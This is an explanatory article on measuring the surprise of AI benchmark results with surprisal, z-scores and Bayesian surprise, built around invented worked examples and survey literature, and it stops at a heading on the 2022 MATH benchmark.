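# How surprising was an AI release? Surprisal, Bayesian surprise and z-scores compared

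## Forecasts, results and three measures of surprise

A result is surprising when it differs from what somebody expected. Statistics and information theory offer several ways to quantify that difference, and three are useful for releases of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Surprisal measures how improbable the forecaster thought the result was. A z-score measures how far the result is from the centre of the forecast, in units of the forecast's spread. Bayesian surprise measures how much the result changes beliefs about some larger matter, such as the pace of AI progress.

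Developers usually publish a new system's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks (such as mathematics problems or programming jobs) with a rule for marking the answers. For a number of releases between 2022 and 2026, forecasters wrote down their expectations beforehand, so we can compare them with the results. A score can fall far outside what forecasters thought likely and still give them almost no reason to change their minds about AI progress, while another score that is no more improbable can overturn their whole view. Explaining this difference requires distinguishing the three measures of surprise.

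### What has to be on record

A measurement of surprise starts with a question, a resolution rule with a date, and a forecast distribution, all written down before the result is known. They must come first because anyone can claim afterwards to have been surprised or to have expected the result.

The question concerns a release outcome, which is a result that comes with or after the release of an AI system, such as a benchmark score or a competition medal. The resolution rule sets what will count as the answer, and by what date. This rule needs to be detailed. For example, "What will be the best score on this benchmark by 31 December?" does not specify whether a developer's own unverified figure counts, whether the system may run code or try each problem a hundred times, or what happens if the organisers correct faulty problems partway through the year. If the score is 62% under one reading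 of the rule and 75% under another, the choice of reading can affect the measured surprise more than anything about the system does.

The forecast distribution is the set of probabilities, adding up to one, that the forecaster gave to every possible outcome before anyone knew the result. Forecasters often publish less than this. A single number ("I expect 50%") is no use for any of the three measures because it doesn't show how large an error the forecaster thought plausible. A forecast interval, which is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability such as 90%, is more useful. Together with an assumption about the distribution's shape, it can stand in for the full distribution. For example, suppose the 90% interval runs from 35 to 65 and the forecaster had a normal distribution (the bell curve) in mind. Ninety percent of a normal distribution lies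 within 1.645 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of its mean, so the standard deviation is half the interval's width divided by 1.645, or 15 ÷ 1.645, which is about 9.1 points. This estimate is only as good as the assumption of normality.

The record should also include the date the forecaster finalised the numbers, because someone forecasting the night before a release can use rumours and the scores of last month's systems, which were not available a year earlier.

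### Beliefs, likelihoods and bits

Most forecasts depend on a view of how fast the field is moving. The hypothesis space is the set of rival views that the forecaster takes seriously, for example "progress is steady" and "progress is fast". The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the result, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the result if a given hypothesis is true. People easily confuse the likelihood with the probability of the hypothesis, but a very implausible hypothesis can still give a result a high likelihood.

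These quantities fit together in two steps. Averaging the likelihoods, with the priors as weights, gives the forecast probability of the result, here written p. Bayes' theorem then gives the new belief in each hypothesis h:

posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) ÷ p

With only two hypotheses, a shortcut is to multiply the old odds by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two likelihoods. The result is the new odds.

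Surprise is measured in bits, a unit from communication engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information with logarithms and credited J. W. Tukey with the name "bit" for the base-2 unit. An event with probability one half, such as heads on a fair coin, carries one bit of surprise. Ten heads in a row have probability 1/1024 and carry ten bits. The logarithm is convenient because it lets us add the surprise of independent events instead of multiplying their probabilities.

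### The three measures defined

The surprisal of a result is

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the forecaster had given to what happened. Forecasting sites know the same quantity as the log score or log loss, usually with natural logarithms and sometimes with the opposite sign. In Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a large forecasting site, the score is the natural logarithm of that probability: zero for someone who gave the true outcome 100%, and minus infinity for someone who gave it 0%. Dividing such a score by −0.693 converts it into bits of surprisal. *Scoring Rules*, an essay on ways of grading forecasters, describes the log score as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best score on average only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. This is a good reason to trust log-scored forecasts as statements of belief.

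Entropy is the average surprisal a forecaster should expect if the forecast's probabilities are right. It is the sum of each possible outcome's surprisal multiplied by its probability. A desert weather forecast has low entropy, so a surprisal of four bits is remarkable there. The same surprisal may be routine for an open horse race, where entropy is high.

The z-score is

z = (outcome − forecast mean) ÷ forecast standard deviation

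A z-score requires only a forecast's centre and width, so it is the easiest of the three measures to compute from a published interval. But it ignores the shape of the forecast distribution. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million, or 21.7 bits. Under a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation but fatter tails, it is about 1 in 2,400, or 11.2 bits. (Both are calculated from the standard formulas.) A forecaster who reports only an interval has not specified which distribution they meant.

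Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

Bayesian surprise = sum over all hypotheses h of posterior(h) × log₂ [posterior(h) ÷ prior(h)]

Itti and Baldi give this formula in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. They proposed the name "wow" for the surprise of a single hypothesis whose probability doubles, and with logarithms to base 2 a wow is the same size as a bit. Bayesian surprise is zero if the result leaves the probability of every hypothesis unchanged, however improbable the result. Computing it requires everything that surprisal requires, plus a stated hypothesis space, a prior over it and the likelihoods. Few forecasters publish those, so for real releases somebody usually has to assume them.

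### One invented benchmark, worked through

Suppose a forecaster expects the next AI system to score between 30% and 80% on a benchmark, and divides that range into five bands. She considers two hypotheses about the rate of progress, "steady" with a prior of 0.8 and "fast" with a prior of 0.2, and estimates the probability of each band under each hypothesis. The table shows these likelihoods, which are invented, in two columns. The columns to their right are calculated, assuming the result falls at the middle of its band.

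| Score band | Likelihood if steady | Likelihood if fast | Forecast probability | Surprisal (bits) | z-score | Belief in "fast" afterwards | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 2.56 | −1.38 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 40–50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.25 | −0.42 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 50–60% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.94 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 60–70% | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
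| 70–80% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 4.32 | 2.46 | 0.84 | 1.37 |

The system scores 75%, which falls in the top band. The forecast probability of that band was 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05, so the surprisal is −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. The entropy of the whole forecast is 2.01 bits, so the surprisal was a little over twice what the forecaster should have expected on average.

The midpoints of the bands and their probabilities give a forecast mean of 49.4 and a standard deviation of 10.4. The result is 25.6 points above the mean, so its z-score is 25.6 ÷ 10.4, or about 2.46.

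The result was 0.21 ÷ 0.01 = 21 times as probable under "fast" as under "steady". This ratio, the Bayes factor, raises the odds of "fast" to "steady" from 1:4 to 21:4, which takes the belief in "fast" from 0.20 to 0.84. The Bayesian surprise is therefore 0.84 × log₂(0.84 ÷ 0.20) + 0.16 × log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.80) = 1.74 − 0.37 = 1.37 bits.

In the top band all three measures are at their highest, and a reader who looked only there might think them interchangeable. The third row is enough to dispel that. A score of 55% is more surprising than a score of 45% by surprisal (1.94 bits against 1.25), and it also lies slightly further from the mean, yet it leaves the forecaster's beliefs practically untouched, because both hypotheses had made it about equally probable. (With score bands, Bayesian surprise is always a part of the surprisal and never exceeds it.)

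The measures also differ in how they treat a near miss. Surprisal depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the band the result fell in, not on whether she put the rest in neighbouring bands or at the other end of the scale. Metaculus calls scores that use the whole distribution "global" and considers their sensitivity to location an advantage. A z-score is also sensitive to location, but only through the mean and standard deviation.

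Bayesian surprise also depends on how finely the forecaster divides her hypotheses. Suppose she considers the possibility that the benchmark's problems had leaked into the system's training data. She splits "steady" into "steady, no leak", with a prior of 0.78, and "steady, with a leak", with a prior of 0.02, and gives a score in the top band a likelihood of 0.35 if there was a leak. The no-leak likelihood must then be about 0.0013 to keep the overall likelihood under "steady" at 0.01. After the score of 75%, belief in "fast" is still 0.84 and the surprisal is still 4.32 bits. But belief in a leak rises from 0.02 to 0.14, and the Bayesian surprise rises from 1.37 to 2.03 bits (again calculated from invented numbers). The release is the same, but the larger figure includes what she learned about leaks. Splitting hypotheses more finely can raise Bayesian surprise but never lower it, so a figure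 in bits means little unless the hypotheses are reported with it.

### Scores on a continuous scale

The example used bands for convenience, but many forecasters draw a smooth curve, on which any exact score has probability zero. The curve gives a density, which is a probability per unit of score. According to *Scoring Rules*, the usual practice is to take the logarithm of that density. The resulting surprisal depends on the units in which the score is measured.

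If a normal forecast has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the result is 75%, the normal formula gives a density of 0.00175 per percentage point at the result. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that density is 9.16. If scores are written as fractions between 0 and 1 instead, the density is a hundred times as high, 0.175, and the answer is 2.51. The forecast and the result are the same, so the gap of 6.64 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 100, comes only from the change of units. With fractions, a result exactly at the forecast mean has a "surprisal" of about −2 bits. Shannon noted the same difficulty with the entropy of continuous quantities, which depends on the coordinate system and can be negative. He also noted that the difference between two entropies does not depend on the coordinates, because both entropies change by the same amount.

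One remedy is to return to score bands. The normal forecast above gives the band from 70 to 80 a probability of 0.0214, or 5.55 bits of surprisal, whether scores are written as percentages or fractions. The surprisal still depends on the band's width, so a one-point band around 75 carries 9.16 bits. Bands therefore work well when the forecaster fixed them in advance, but badly when an analyst draws them around the result afterwards.

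Percentiles avoid the choice of width. The forecast gave a probability of 0.0062 to a score of 75% or more, which is about 1 chance in 161, or 7.33 bits. A percentile is easy to explain, and it stays the same under any change of scale that keeps the scores in order, such as a change from hours to the logarithm of hours. But it is a different quantity from surprisal. Even a result at the forecast's median has a probability of one half of being matched or beaten, so it counts as one bit. Using percentiles also requires deciding whether only high scores count as extreme, or low ones as well.

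The third method compares the density at the result with the density at the peak of the curve. In the example, the peak is about 23 times as high, which gives 4.51 bits. A result exactly at the peak gets zero. Switching from percentages to fractions multiplies both densities by 100, so their ratio stays the same. Switching to a logarithmic scale changes the ratio because it stretches the scale by different amounts at different points, so the scale has to be recorded for this method too.

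Bayesian surprise does not depend on the scale of measurement, because it compares the densities that rival hypotheses gave to the same result, and a change of scale multiplies all of them by the same factor. Relabelling the hypotheses does not affect it either, and Itti and Baldi list this invariance among the advantages of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### Where the measures come from

Shannon studied how to reproduce a message at the far end of a channel. He treated the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" and considered only that each message is selected from a set of possible ones. He also proved that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty, up to the choice of unit, that meets three conditions: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and it stays the same when one breaks a choice into successive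 steps. A benchmark forecast fits this scheme, with score bands in place of messages.

Kullback and Leibler (1951) generalised Shannon's definition in *On information and sufficiency*. They were interested in telling statistical populations apart, and one name for their divergence is "information for discrimination" (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*). The divergence of one distribution from another generally changes if the two are swapped.

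In *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, the computer scientist Pierre Baldi (2002) applied this divergence to an observer's beliefs. He objected that Shannon's theory ignores the observer. The genome of the AIDS virus, a string of about 10,000 letters, means a great deal to a virologist and nothing to most other people. Television "snow", the random flicker of a set without a signal, is the most informative programme by Shannon's measure because every frame is extremely improbable, yet it is also the most boring. Baldi instead measured the distance between the observer's prior and posterior. The first frames of snow may change a viewer's beliefs considerably (perhaps there is a storm, or a coup), but once the viewer expects random pixels, further frames change nothing. Baldi summarised the difference by saying that Shannon's definition varies the data under a fixed model, while surprise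 varies the model for fixed data.

Baldi and Laurent Itti then tested the idea on human attention by tracking the eyes of eight people as they watched video clips. Of 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places that were more surprising than average by the Bayesian measure, and the share rose to 84% where all four viewers of a clip had looked at the same spot. The measure predicted gaze better than a rival based on outliers. This is decent evidence about where people look, but not about whether a forecaster should revise her beliefs. For that purpose, the support for the measure comes from Bayes' theorem. Baldi and Itti (2010) later set out the theory again in *Of bits and wows*, published in the journal *Neural Networks*.

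Itti and Baldi call their definition the only consistent one under minimal assumptions, which seems too strong. In 2002 Baldi had taken the divergence in the opposite direction, weighting by the prior instead of the posterior, and had remarked that the asymmetry makes little difference in most cases. It makes little difference in the invented example, where weighting by the prior gives 1.44 bits instead of 1.37. But if a score of 75% had zero probability under "steady", belief in "fast" would go from 0.2 to 1. The Bayesian surprise would then be 2.32 bits when weighted by the posterior and infinite when weighted by the prior (both calculations). An infinite surprise when one hypothesis is ruled out is hard to use, which is a practical reason to prefer the posterior-weighted form.

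The fullest survey of the field, *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022), collects 18 definitions from neuroscience and machine learning and sorts them into four kinds. Prediction surprise measures the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, and includes surprisal, plain errors and squared errors. Information-gain surprise measures the change in belief, and its main example is Bayesian surprise (in the prior-weighted form). Confidence-corrected surprise is greater for an observer who was more committed to a view. Change-point surprise compares how well the observation fits the current belief with how well it would fit if the observer started afresh, and so indicates whether the world has changed.

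The z-score is not among the 18, but it is closely related to the squared error, which squares the forecast error instead of dividing it by the forecast's spread. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that for a normal forecast of fixed spread, squared error and surprisal rank all results in the same order, so no experiment could distinguish them. They also prove that Bayesian surprise is not a function of surprisal alone. A forecaster who suspects that AI progress has recently sped up does not need a fourth measure to account for such a change-point. She can add "the pace changed this year" to her hypothesis space, give it a prior and likelihoods like any other hypothesis, and update using Bayes' theorem.

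## Why a surprising result can justify only a small change of belief

In the invented example, a score of 75% had a surprisal of 4.32 bits for the forecaster, but it changed her beliefs about the pace of progress by only 1.37 bits. Bayes' theorem accounts exactly for the other 2.95 bits, and the same calculation works for any result and any set of hypotheses.

### How surprisal divides

If we divide both sides of Bayes' theorem by the prior, take logarithms and rearrange, we get, for each hypothesis h,

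−log₂ p = log₂ [posterior(h) ÷ prior(h)] − log₂ likelihood(h)

The left side is the surprisal, and it is the same number whichever hypothesis we pick. We can therefore average the equation over all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability, without changing the left side. On the right, the average of the first term is the Bayesian surprise, by definition. The average of the second term is the remaining surprisal, which measures how improbable the result still looks under the hypotheses the forecaster believes afterwards. So

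surprisal = Bayesian surprise + remaining surprisal

In the example, the top band had a probability of 0.21 (2.25 bits) under "fast" and 0.01 (6.64 bits) under "steady". Weighted by the posteriors of 0.84 and 0.16, these surprisals average 2.95 bits. Even someone certain that progress is fast would have given that band only about one chance in five, so learning the pace does not explain this part of the surprisal.

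When the outcomes are discrete, such as score bands or medals, no likelihood exceeds one, so the remaining surprisal is never negative and Bayesian surprise can't exceed surprisal. The two are equal only if every hypothesis the forecaster still believes had made the result certain. Bayesian surprise can be zero however large the surprisal is, because the remaining surprisal can account for all of it. The score of 55% came close to this, with 1.94 bits of surprisal and only 0.004 bits of Bayesian surprise.

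The prior also limits how large Bayesian surprise can be. Bayesian surprise is largest when the forecaster becomes certain of the hypothesis she had thought least probable. If her prior for "fast" is 0.2, the maximum is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Even a score with a probability of one in a billion could not change her beliefs between these two hypotheses by more than that.

She can also calculate in advance how much she should expect to learn. Weighted by the forecast probabilities, the average surprisal over the five bands is 2.01 bits (the entropy), and the average Bayesian surprise is 0.23 bits (the mutual information between the hypotheses and the result). About 89% of the surprisal she should expect from this benchmark is therefore unrelated to the pace of progress.

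### Television snow and rival hypotheses

Television snow, Baldi's example of a programme that is both boring and rich in Shannon's information, shows how lopsided the division can be. Suppose a screen has 640 × 480 pixels, and snow makes each one black or white with probability one half. For a viewer who expects snow, every frame then has a surprisal of 307,200 bits. Now take a viewer who switches on expecting a programme and gives a broken signal a prior of 1 in 1,000. The surprisal of the first frame is about 307,210 bits. Ten of those bits are Bayesian surprise, because the belief in a broken signal jumps from 0.001 to practically one. The other 307,200 are remaining surprisal. With the second frame the viewer gets another 307,200 bits of surprisal and practically no Bayesian surprise. (These are calculations, and they assume that a working channel would almost never show such a frame.)

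Itti and Baldi noticed the same pattern in their video experiments. A light blinking on a still background stays an outlier for as long as it blinks but is surprising only briefly.

A coin example shows that a rare event need not change a belief much. Ten heads in a row and one particular jumbled sequence of ten tosses are equally improbable with a fair coin, at 1 in 1,024. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.99 to a fair coin and 0.01 to a coin with two heads. The jumbled sequence then has 10.01 bits of surprisal, of which only 0.01 is Bayesian surprise. Ten heads have 6.51 bits of surprisal, because the possibility of a two-headed coin makes them more probable, but 5.63 of those bits are Bayesian surprise. Seeing ten heads raises the observer's belief in a two-headed coin from 0.01 to 0.91, so it changes the observer's belief much more than the jumbled sequence does, despite its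 lower surprisal.

Philosophers and statisticians had discussed this difference before anyone proposed Bayesian surprise. Warren Weaver, in *Probability, Rarity, Interest, and Surprise* (1948), distinguished rare events from surprising ones. Paul Horwich, in *Probability and Evidence* (1982), traced the difference to a rival hypothesis under which the event would have been more probable. The rival also needs a prior that isn't negligible. If the two-headed coin has a prior of one in a million, ten heads raise its probability only to about one in a thousand, and most people would call the run a coincidence. According to Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (2016), Griffiths and Tenenbaum likewise define a coincidence as an event that an alternative explanation fits better, but without enough support yet for anyone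 to adopt that explanation. Another ten heads would raise the probability of the two-headed coin to about 51%.

Itti and Baldi drew a practical warning from cases where the rival fits no better. If a result has a tiny probability under a hypothesis and an equally tiny one under its only alternative, a method that looks for outliers will flag it, although it is useless for choosing between the two. Suppose that a system everyone expected to score at least 30% on the invented benchmark scores 4%, and that "steady" and "fast" had each given this a probability of 0.001. The surprisal is about 10 bits and the Bayesian surprise is zero. The forecaster might reasonably suspect that the marking software had crashed, but the calculation can reflect her suspicion only if a crash is among her hypotheses. (A very large surprisal can also be a sign that the forecasting model is wrong, a possibility that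 the MATH benchmark raised in 2022.)

### When the result is a noisy measurement

Many beliefs about AI progress concern a quantity, and a score is a rough measurement of it. Suppose the forecaster wants to know the score that the current pace of progress would produce on average, which we can call the underlying level. Her belief about it is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance t². The actual score x differs from the level by random noise with variance s². (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) If the two are independent, their variances add, so her forecast for the score has variance t² + s² and the z-score is

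z = (x − μ) ÷ √(t² + s²)

Bayes' theorem then gives a normal posterior with mean μ + K(x − μ) and variance (1 − K)t², where

K = t² ÷ (t² + s²)

The gain, K, is the share of the unexpected deviation by which she shifts her belief. K is close to zero when the measurement is mostly noise and close to one when it is precise.

For two normal distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to 1.44 bits) is

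½ [v₁ ÷ v₀ + (m₁ − m₀)² ÷ v₀ − 1 − ln(v₁ ÷ v₀)]

with m₀ and v₀ for the prior's mean and variance and m₁ and v₁ for the posterior's. Here the ratio of the variances is 1 − K. The squared shift of the mean, divided by t², is K²(x − μ)² ÷ t², which simplifies to Kz². Substituting both gives

Bayesian surprise = ½ [K(z² − 1) − ln(1 − K)] nats

All the figures in the table are calculated from the formula, for a forecast with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. In every row t² + s² is 100, and only the split between t² and s² changes.

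| Score | z-score | K | Estimate of the level afterwards | Standard deviation of the belief, before and after | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 0.1 | 53% | 3.2, then 3.0 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.5 | 65% | 7.1, then 5.0 | 3.39 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.9 | 77% | 9.5, then 3.0 | 6.85 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.9 | 50% | 9.5, then 3.0 | 1.01 |

The forecast for the score is the same in the first three rows, so a score of 80% has the same z-score and surprisal in each. But the Bayesian surprise is more than ten times as large in the third row as in the first. The forecaster attributes 27 of the 30 unexpected points to noise when the gain is 0.1, and three when it is 0.9.

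In the last row, the score is exactly what she expected, so her best estimate stays at 50%, but her uncertainty falls from 9.5 points to 3. She therefore learns more from this expected but precise result (1.01 bits) than from the surprising but noisy one in the first row (0.65 bits). With a gain of 0.1, a score would have to lie 3.7 standard deviations from the forecast for her to learn as much.

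The gain depends on the question as much as on the benchmark. On a 500-question test, chance in the selection of questions adds a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, or a variance of 5, to the score of a system that answers about half of them correctly. In an invented example where the total variance is 100, uncertainty about the pace of progress contributes another 10, and uncertainty about the developer's own choices, such as how much it trained on similar problems, contributes the remaining 85. For the question "how good is this system at this test?", only the 5 counts as noise, so the gain is 0.95 and a score three standard deviations out gives 7.6 bits of Bayesian surprise. For the question "how fast is the field moving?", the developer's choices are also noise, so the gain falls to 0.1 and the same score gives 0.65 bits. Someone can therefore be astonished by the system and hardly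 change her view of the field without being inconsistent.

Scores are continuous in this model, so the upper limit from the previous derivation holds only after the forecaster has divided them into bands. A z-score of 3 amounts to 6.49 bits when measured against the peak of the forecast, slightly less than the 6.85 bits of Bayesian surprise in the third row. In a one-point band, the same score has 11.1 bits of surprisal, well above the Bayesian surprise.

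The gain in this model may also be wrong for extreme results. It is the same for a z-score of 10 as for a z-score of 1, because the forecaster treats both variances as known. A real forecaster does not know them. She should attribute more of an extreme deviation to noise if large measurement errors happen more often than a normal distribution implies, and less if instead the underlying level sometimes jumps.

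### Should anyone learn from dramatic events?

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander uses this reasoning to argue that people change their beliefs far too much after single shocking events. His opening example is whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. He imagines someone who finds two theories equally likely, one giving a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic from a laboratory leak and the other giving 10%. By his figures, proof of a leak would raise belief in the 33% theory to 76%, and the chance of another such pandemic in the next decade from about 21% to 27.5%. Ruling out a leak would lower that chance to about 20%. He says anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% as well.

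The decomposition supports his conclusion. Under his assumptions, a proven leak has a surprisal of 2.22 bits, but only 0.22 bits of that are Bayesian surprise, calculated from his likelihoods. The probability of the event differs by a factor of only 3.3 between the rival theories. The forecast for the next decade changes even less than the belief in the theories. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a measure of this change called postdictive surprise, the divergence between the old and new predictions of the next observation. It is about 0.015 bits here, taken from the new prediction to the old.

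Alexander applies the argument to terrorism, mass shootings and scandals. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, he suggests, an analyst could have fitted a distribution to past attacks and concluded that an enormous one would happen perhaps once in fifty years. After the attacks, the analyst should have checked that estimate and otherwise carried on. There have already been more than a hundred mass shootings, so one more adds almost nothing to what we know about who commits them. He also describes how the effective altruism movement, to which he belongs, took the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as evidence that companies need strong boards, and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive as evidence that strong boards are dangerous.

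Alexander allows for exceptions. An event can expose a deeper flaw in the model, such as a new organisation with a new strategy behind an attack. Some events seemed so improbable that a single case should change beliefs a lot. Proof that King Charles is a lizard alien, for example, should make people more suspicious that Joe Biden is one too. A spouse who cheats at the first opportunity has also revealed something about how they will behave next time. In all these cases, the event was much more probable under a rival hypothesis than under the one the forecaster favoured. Alexander also accepts that dramatic events help people to coordinate, because everyone sees that everyone else is paying attention. That can be a reason to act at that moment even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

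The most important reply came from a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who wrote that the argument "seems to assume my priors are more or less accurate". The commenter added that this is unlikely for events that had never seemed worth thinking about. Another commenter made a similar point about people who have no considered model, or only a vague trust that scientists wouldn't be so careless.

The same evidence can justify a much larger change of belief under a different prior. Suppose someone gave 99% to the theory that leaks almost never cause pandemics (a chance of 0.1% per decade) and 1% to Alexander's 33% theory. A proven leak would raise her belief in the 33% theory from 1% to 77%, and her forecast for the next decade from 0.4% to 25%. The Bayesian surprise is 4.3 bits, about twenty times the figure under Alexander's prior, because she ends up with nearly the same beliefs as he does but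 started much further from them. (The numbers are invented and the results calculated.)

Alexander's exception for events that seemed wildly improbable covers her case, so this reply doesn't refute him. But it shows that his advice suits people who had already thought carefully about how often such events happen, and most people haven't. We can tell who had only if they wrote down a forecast beforehand.

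The commenter who questioned the priors also noted that one event can bear on several beliefs at once. The commenter had barely changed their estimate of how often laboratories leak, but had substantially raised their estimate of how often health authorities lie. As with the test of 500 questions, how informative an event is depends on which belief is being considered.

### Objections to Bayesian surprise

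Bayesian surprise depends on the hypothesis space, and dividing that space more finely can raise it, as in the invented example of leaked test problems. Leaving a hypothesis out matters more, because its prior is then zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no evidence can raise the hypothesis's probability above zero. Bayesian surprise also depends on how the observer categorises things. Zarcone and colleagues describe a viewer who speaks no English and groups CNN and the BBC together as channels she cannot understand. Finding one rather than the other on the screen hardly changes her beliefs, but it can change the beliefs of a viewer who tells them apart.

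The direction of the divergence, on which authors differ, also matters for the decomposition. With prior weights, which Modirshanechi and colleagues use, the equation becomes

Bayesian surprise = average surprisal under the prior's hypotheses − surprisal

and surprisal is no longer an upper limit. If "steady" had given a score of 75% a probability of one in a million instead of 0.01, the surprisal would be 4.6 bits, but the prior-weighted Bayesian surprise would be 11.8 bits. Most of the larger figure reflects how badly a now discarded hypothesis had failed.

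Another objection to Bayesian surprise is that a confident observer barely reacts to a real anomaly. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, a study of self-directing machines, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) complain that new observations have less effect as data accumulate, so the observer grows "stubborn". Their example is Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for a particle of its class. They argue that after so many earlier measurements, this one would hardly have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifespans, and anyone relying on Bayesian surprise would have dismissed it as an oddity.

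The normal model reproduces the effect. After 99 equally noisy measurements and a vague starting belief, the gain for the next one is about 0.01, so even a result ten standard deviations from the forecast yields only 0.72 bits of Bayesian surprise. But this calculation covers only uncertainty about the average lifespan. Physicists could also ask whether they had found a new kind of particle. If they gave that a prior of 1 in 1,000, and it made such a lifespan reasonably probable, the same measurement would yield about 10 bits. Wang and colleagues have identified a danger of considering too few hypotheses more than a fault in the formula. This matters in practice because people often leave out the hypothesis that would have led them to change their beliefs substantially.

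Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, raise nearly the opposite complaint. They work on self-driving cars at Waymo and want to detect surprising behaviour on the road. If a car on a motorway has its turn signal on, it may be about to change lanes, or its driver may have forgotten to switch the signal off. Finding out which is true changes a following driver's beliefs, so Bayesian surprise counts it, but neither answer would surprise anyone. The bottom row of the table is another such case, since a score exactly on the forecast still produces 1.01 bits. Their criticism is fair as a point about the word "surprise", but a measure of how much a forecaster has learned should include those bits.

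### Proposed alternatives

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues propose a measure called Antithesis, which counts only outcomes that were less expected than average beforehand and have become more probable since. They also propose Residual Information, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the most likely outcome and that of the actual one. It is zero when the most likely outcome happens, and for a smooth forecast it equals the comparison with the peak of the curve described earlier. Wang and colleagues like that Residual Information is zero for every throw at a dartboard on which all spots are equally likely, whereas surprisal is high for every throw. They object that finding the highest probability requires an all-knowing observer. That is a problem for a machine that doesn't know the true distribution, but a forecaster who has published a curve can read off its peak. However,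 Residual Information only compares a result with a forecast, so it cannot show how far beliefs should move. The evidence for both measures is limited, since Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrate them on two traffic events.

Other measures give more weight to the observer's confidence. The table below applies them to the 75% score on the invented benchmark for two observers. The original forecaster gave "fast" a prior of 0.20, and a more confident colleague gave it 0.01. Both use the same likelihoods, and the table's figures are all calculated.

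| Measure | Prior of 0.20 for "fast" | Prior of 0.01 for "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 4.32 bits | 6.38 bits |
| Bayesian surprise | 1.37 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 2.86 bits | 4.33 bits |
| Bayes factor surprise | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| Rise in the belief in "fast" | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Confidence-corrected surprise is the divergence of the real observer's prior from the posterior of a naive observer, who sees the same result but starts with equal belief in every hypothesis. The colleague's Bayesian surprise is smaller than the forecaster's because her strong prior limits how much she changes her mind, but her confidence-corrected surprise is larger because the result conflicts more with what she believed. The measure therefore does what Wang and colleagues want in the case of the J particle. Awkwardly, it can also be above zero when a result gives the observer no reason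 to change her mind. If both hypotheses had given the result the same probability, the naive observer would have stayed at 50–50, and the colleague's confidence-corrected surprise would still have been 0.92 bits.

Bayes factor surprise compares the probability of the result for someone starting afresh with its probability under the current belief. In the table, starting afresh means returning to equal belief in both hypotheses. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that this ratio determines how far an observer should abandon accumulated beliefs when the world may have changed abruptly. If c is the prior probability of a change, and S is the ratio, the weight on starting afresh should be

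mS ÷ (1 + mS), where m = c ÷ (1 − c)

If a change of pace has a prior probability of 10%, the score of 75% raises that probability to 20% for the forecaster and 50% for her colleague. The formula follows from treating the change as one more hypothesis. Both this measure and confidence-corrected surprise require someone to specify the naive prior, a task Wang and colleagues call challenging and subjective.

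A simpler measure is the change in mean belief. In the normal model this is K(x − μ), so a score of 80% moves the estimate by 3, 15 or 27 points, depending on the gain K. Unlike a divergence in bits, this change has a direction and familiar units, but it is zero for the precise result that confirmed the forecast. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas in *AUTODISCOVERY*, a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them. The system estimates the model's belief by repeatedly asking the model whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after the test. It counts a surprise only if the average belief crosses a threshold, normally 0.5.

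People with science degrees found 67% of the resulting discoveries surprising, compared with 11% when the system searched by asking the model directly whether a finding was surprising. This suggests that measured changes of belief track human surprise better than a model's direct answers do. However, the threshold is crude because it counts a move from 0.49 to 0.51 but not the colleague's move from 0.01 to 0.175, which multiplied her odds on "fast" by 21.

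Mutual information surprise, proposed by Wang and colleagues, differs most from the others. They object that the established measures assess one observation at a time. Their measure tracks how new observations change the mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. A gain suggests that the observer understands the process better, and a shortfall can indicate that the process has changed. In their simulations, including one that maps pollution, a system that reacted to this measure predicted more accurately than systems that reacted to the classical ones. For AI releases, the input might be a system's release date or the computing power used to train it, and the output its score. A single release cannot show whether that relationship has become clearer, so the measure needs a series of results.

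## The MATH benchmark in 2022: a result far outside the forecast interval

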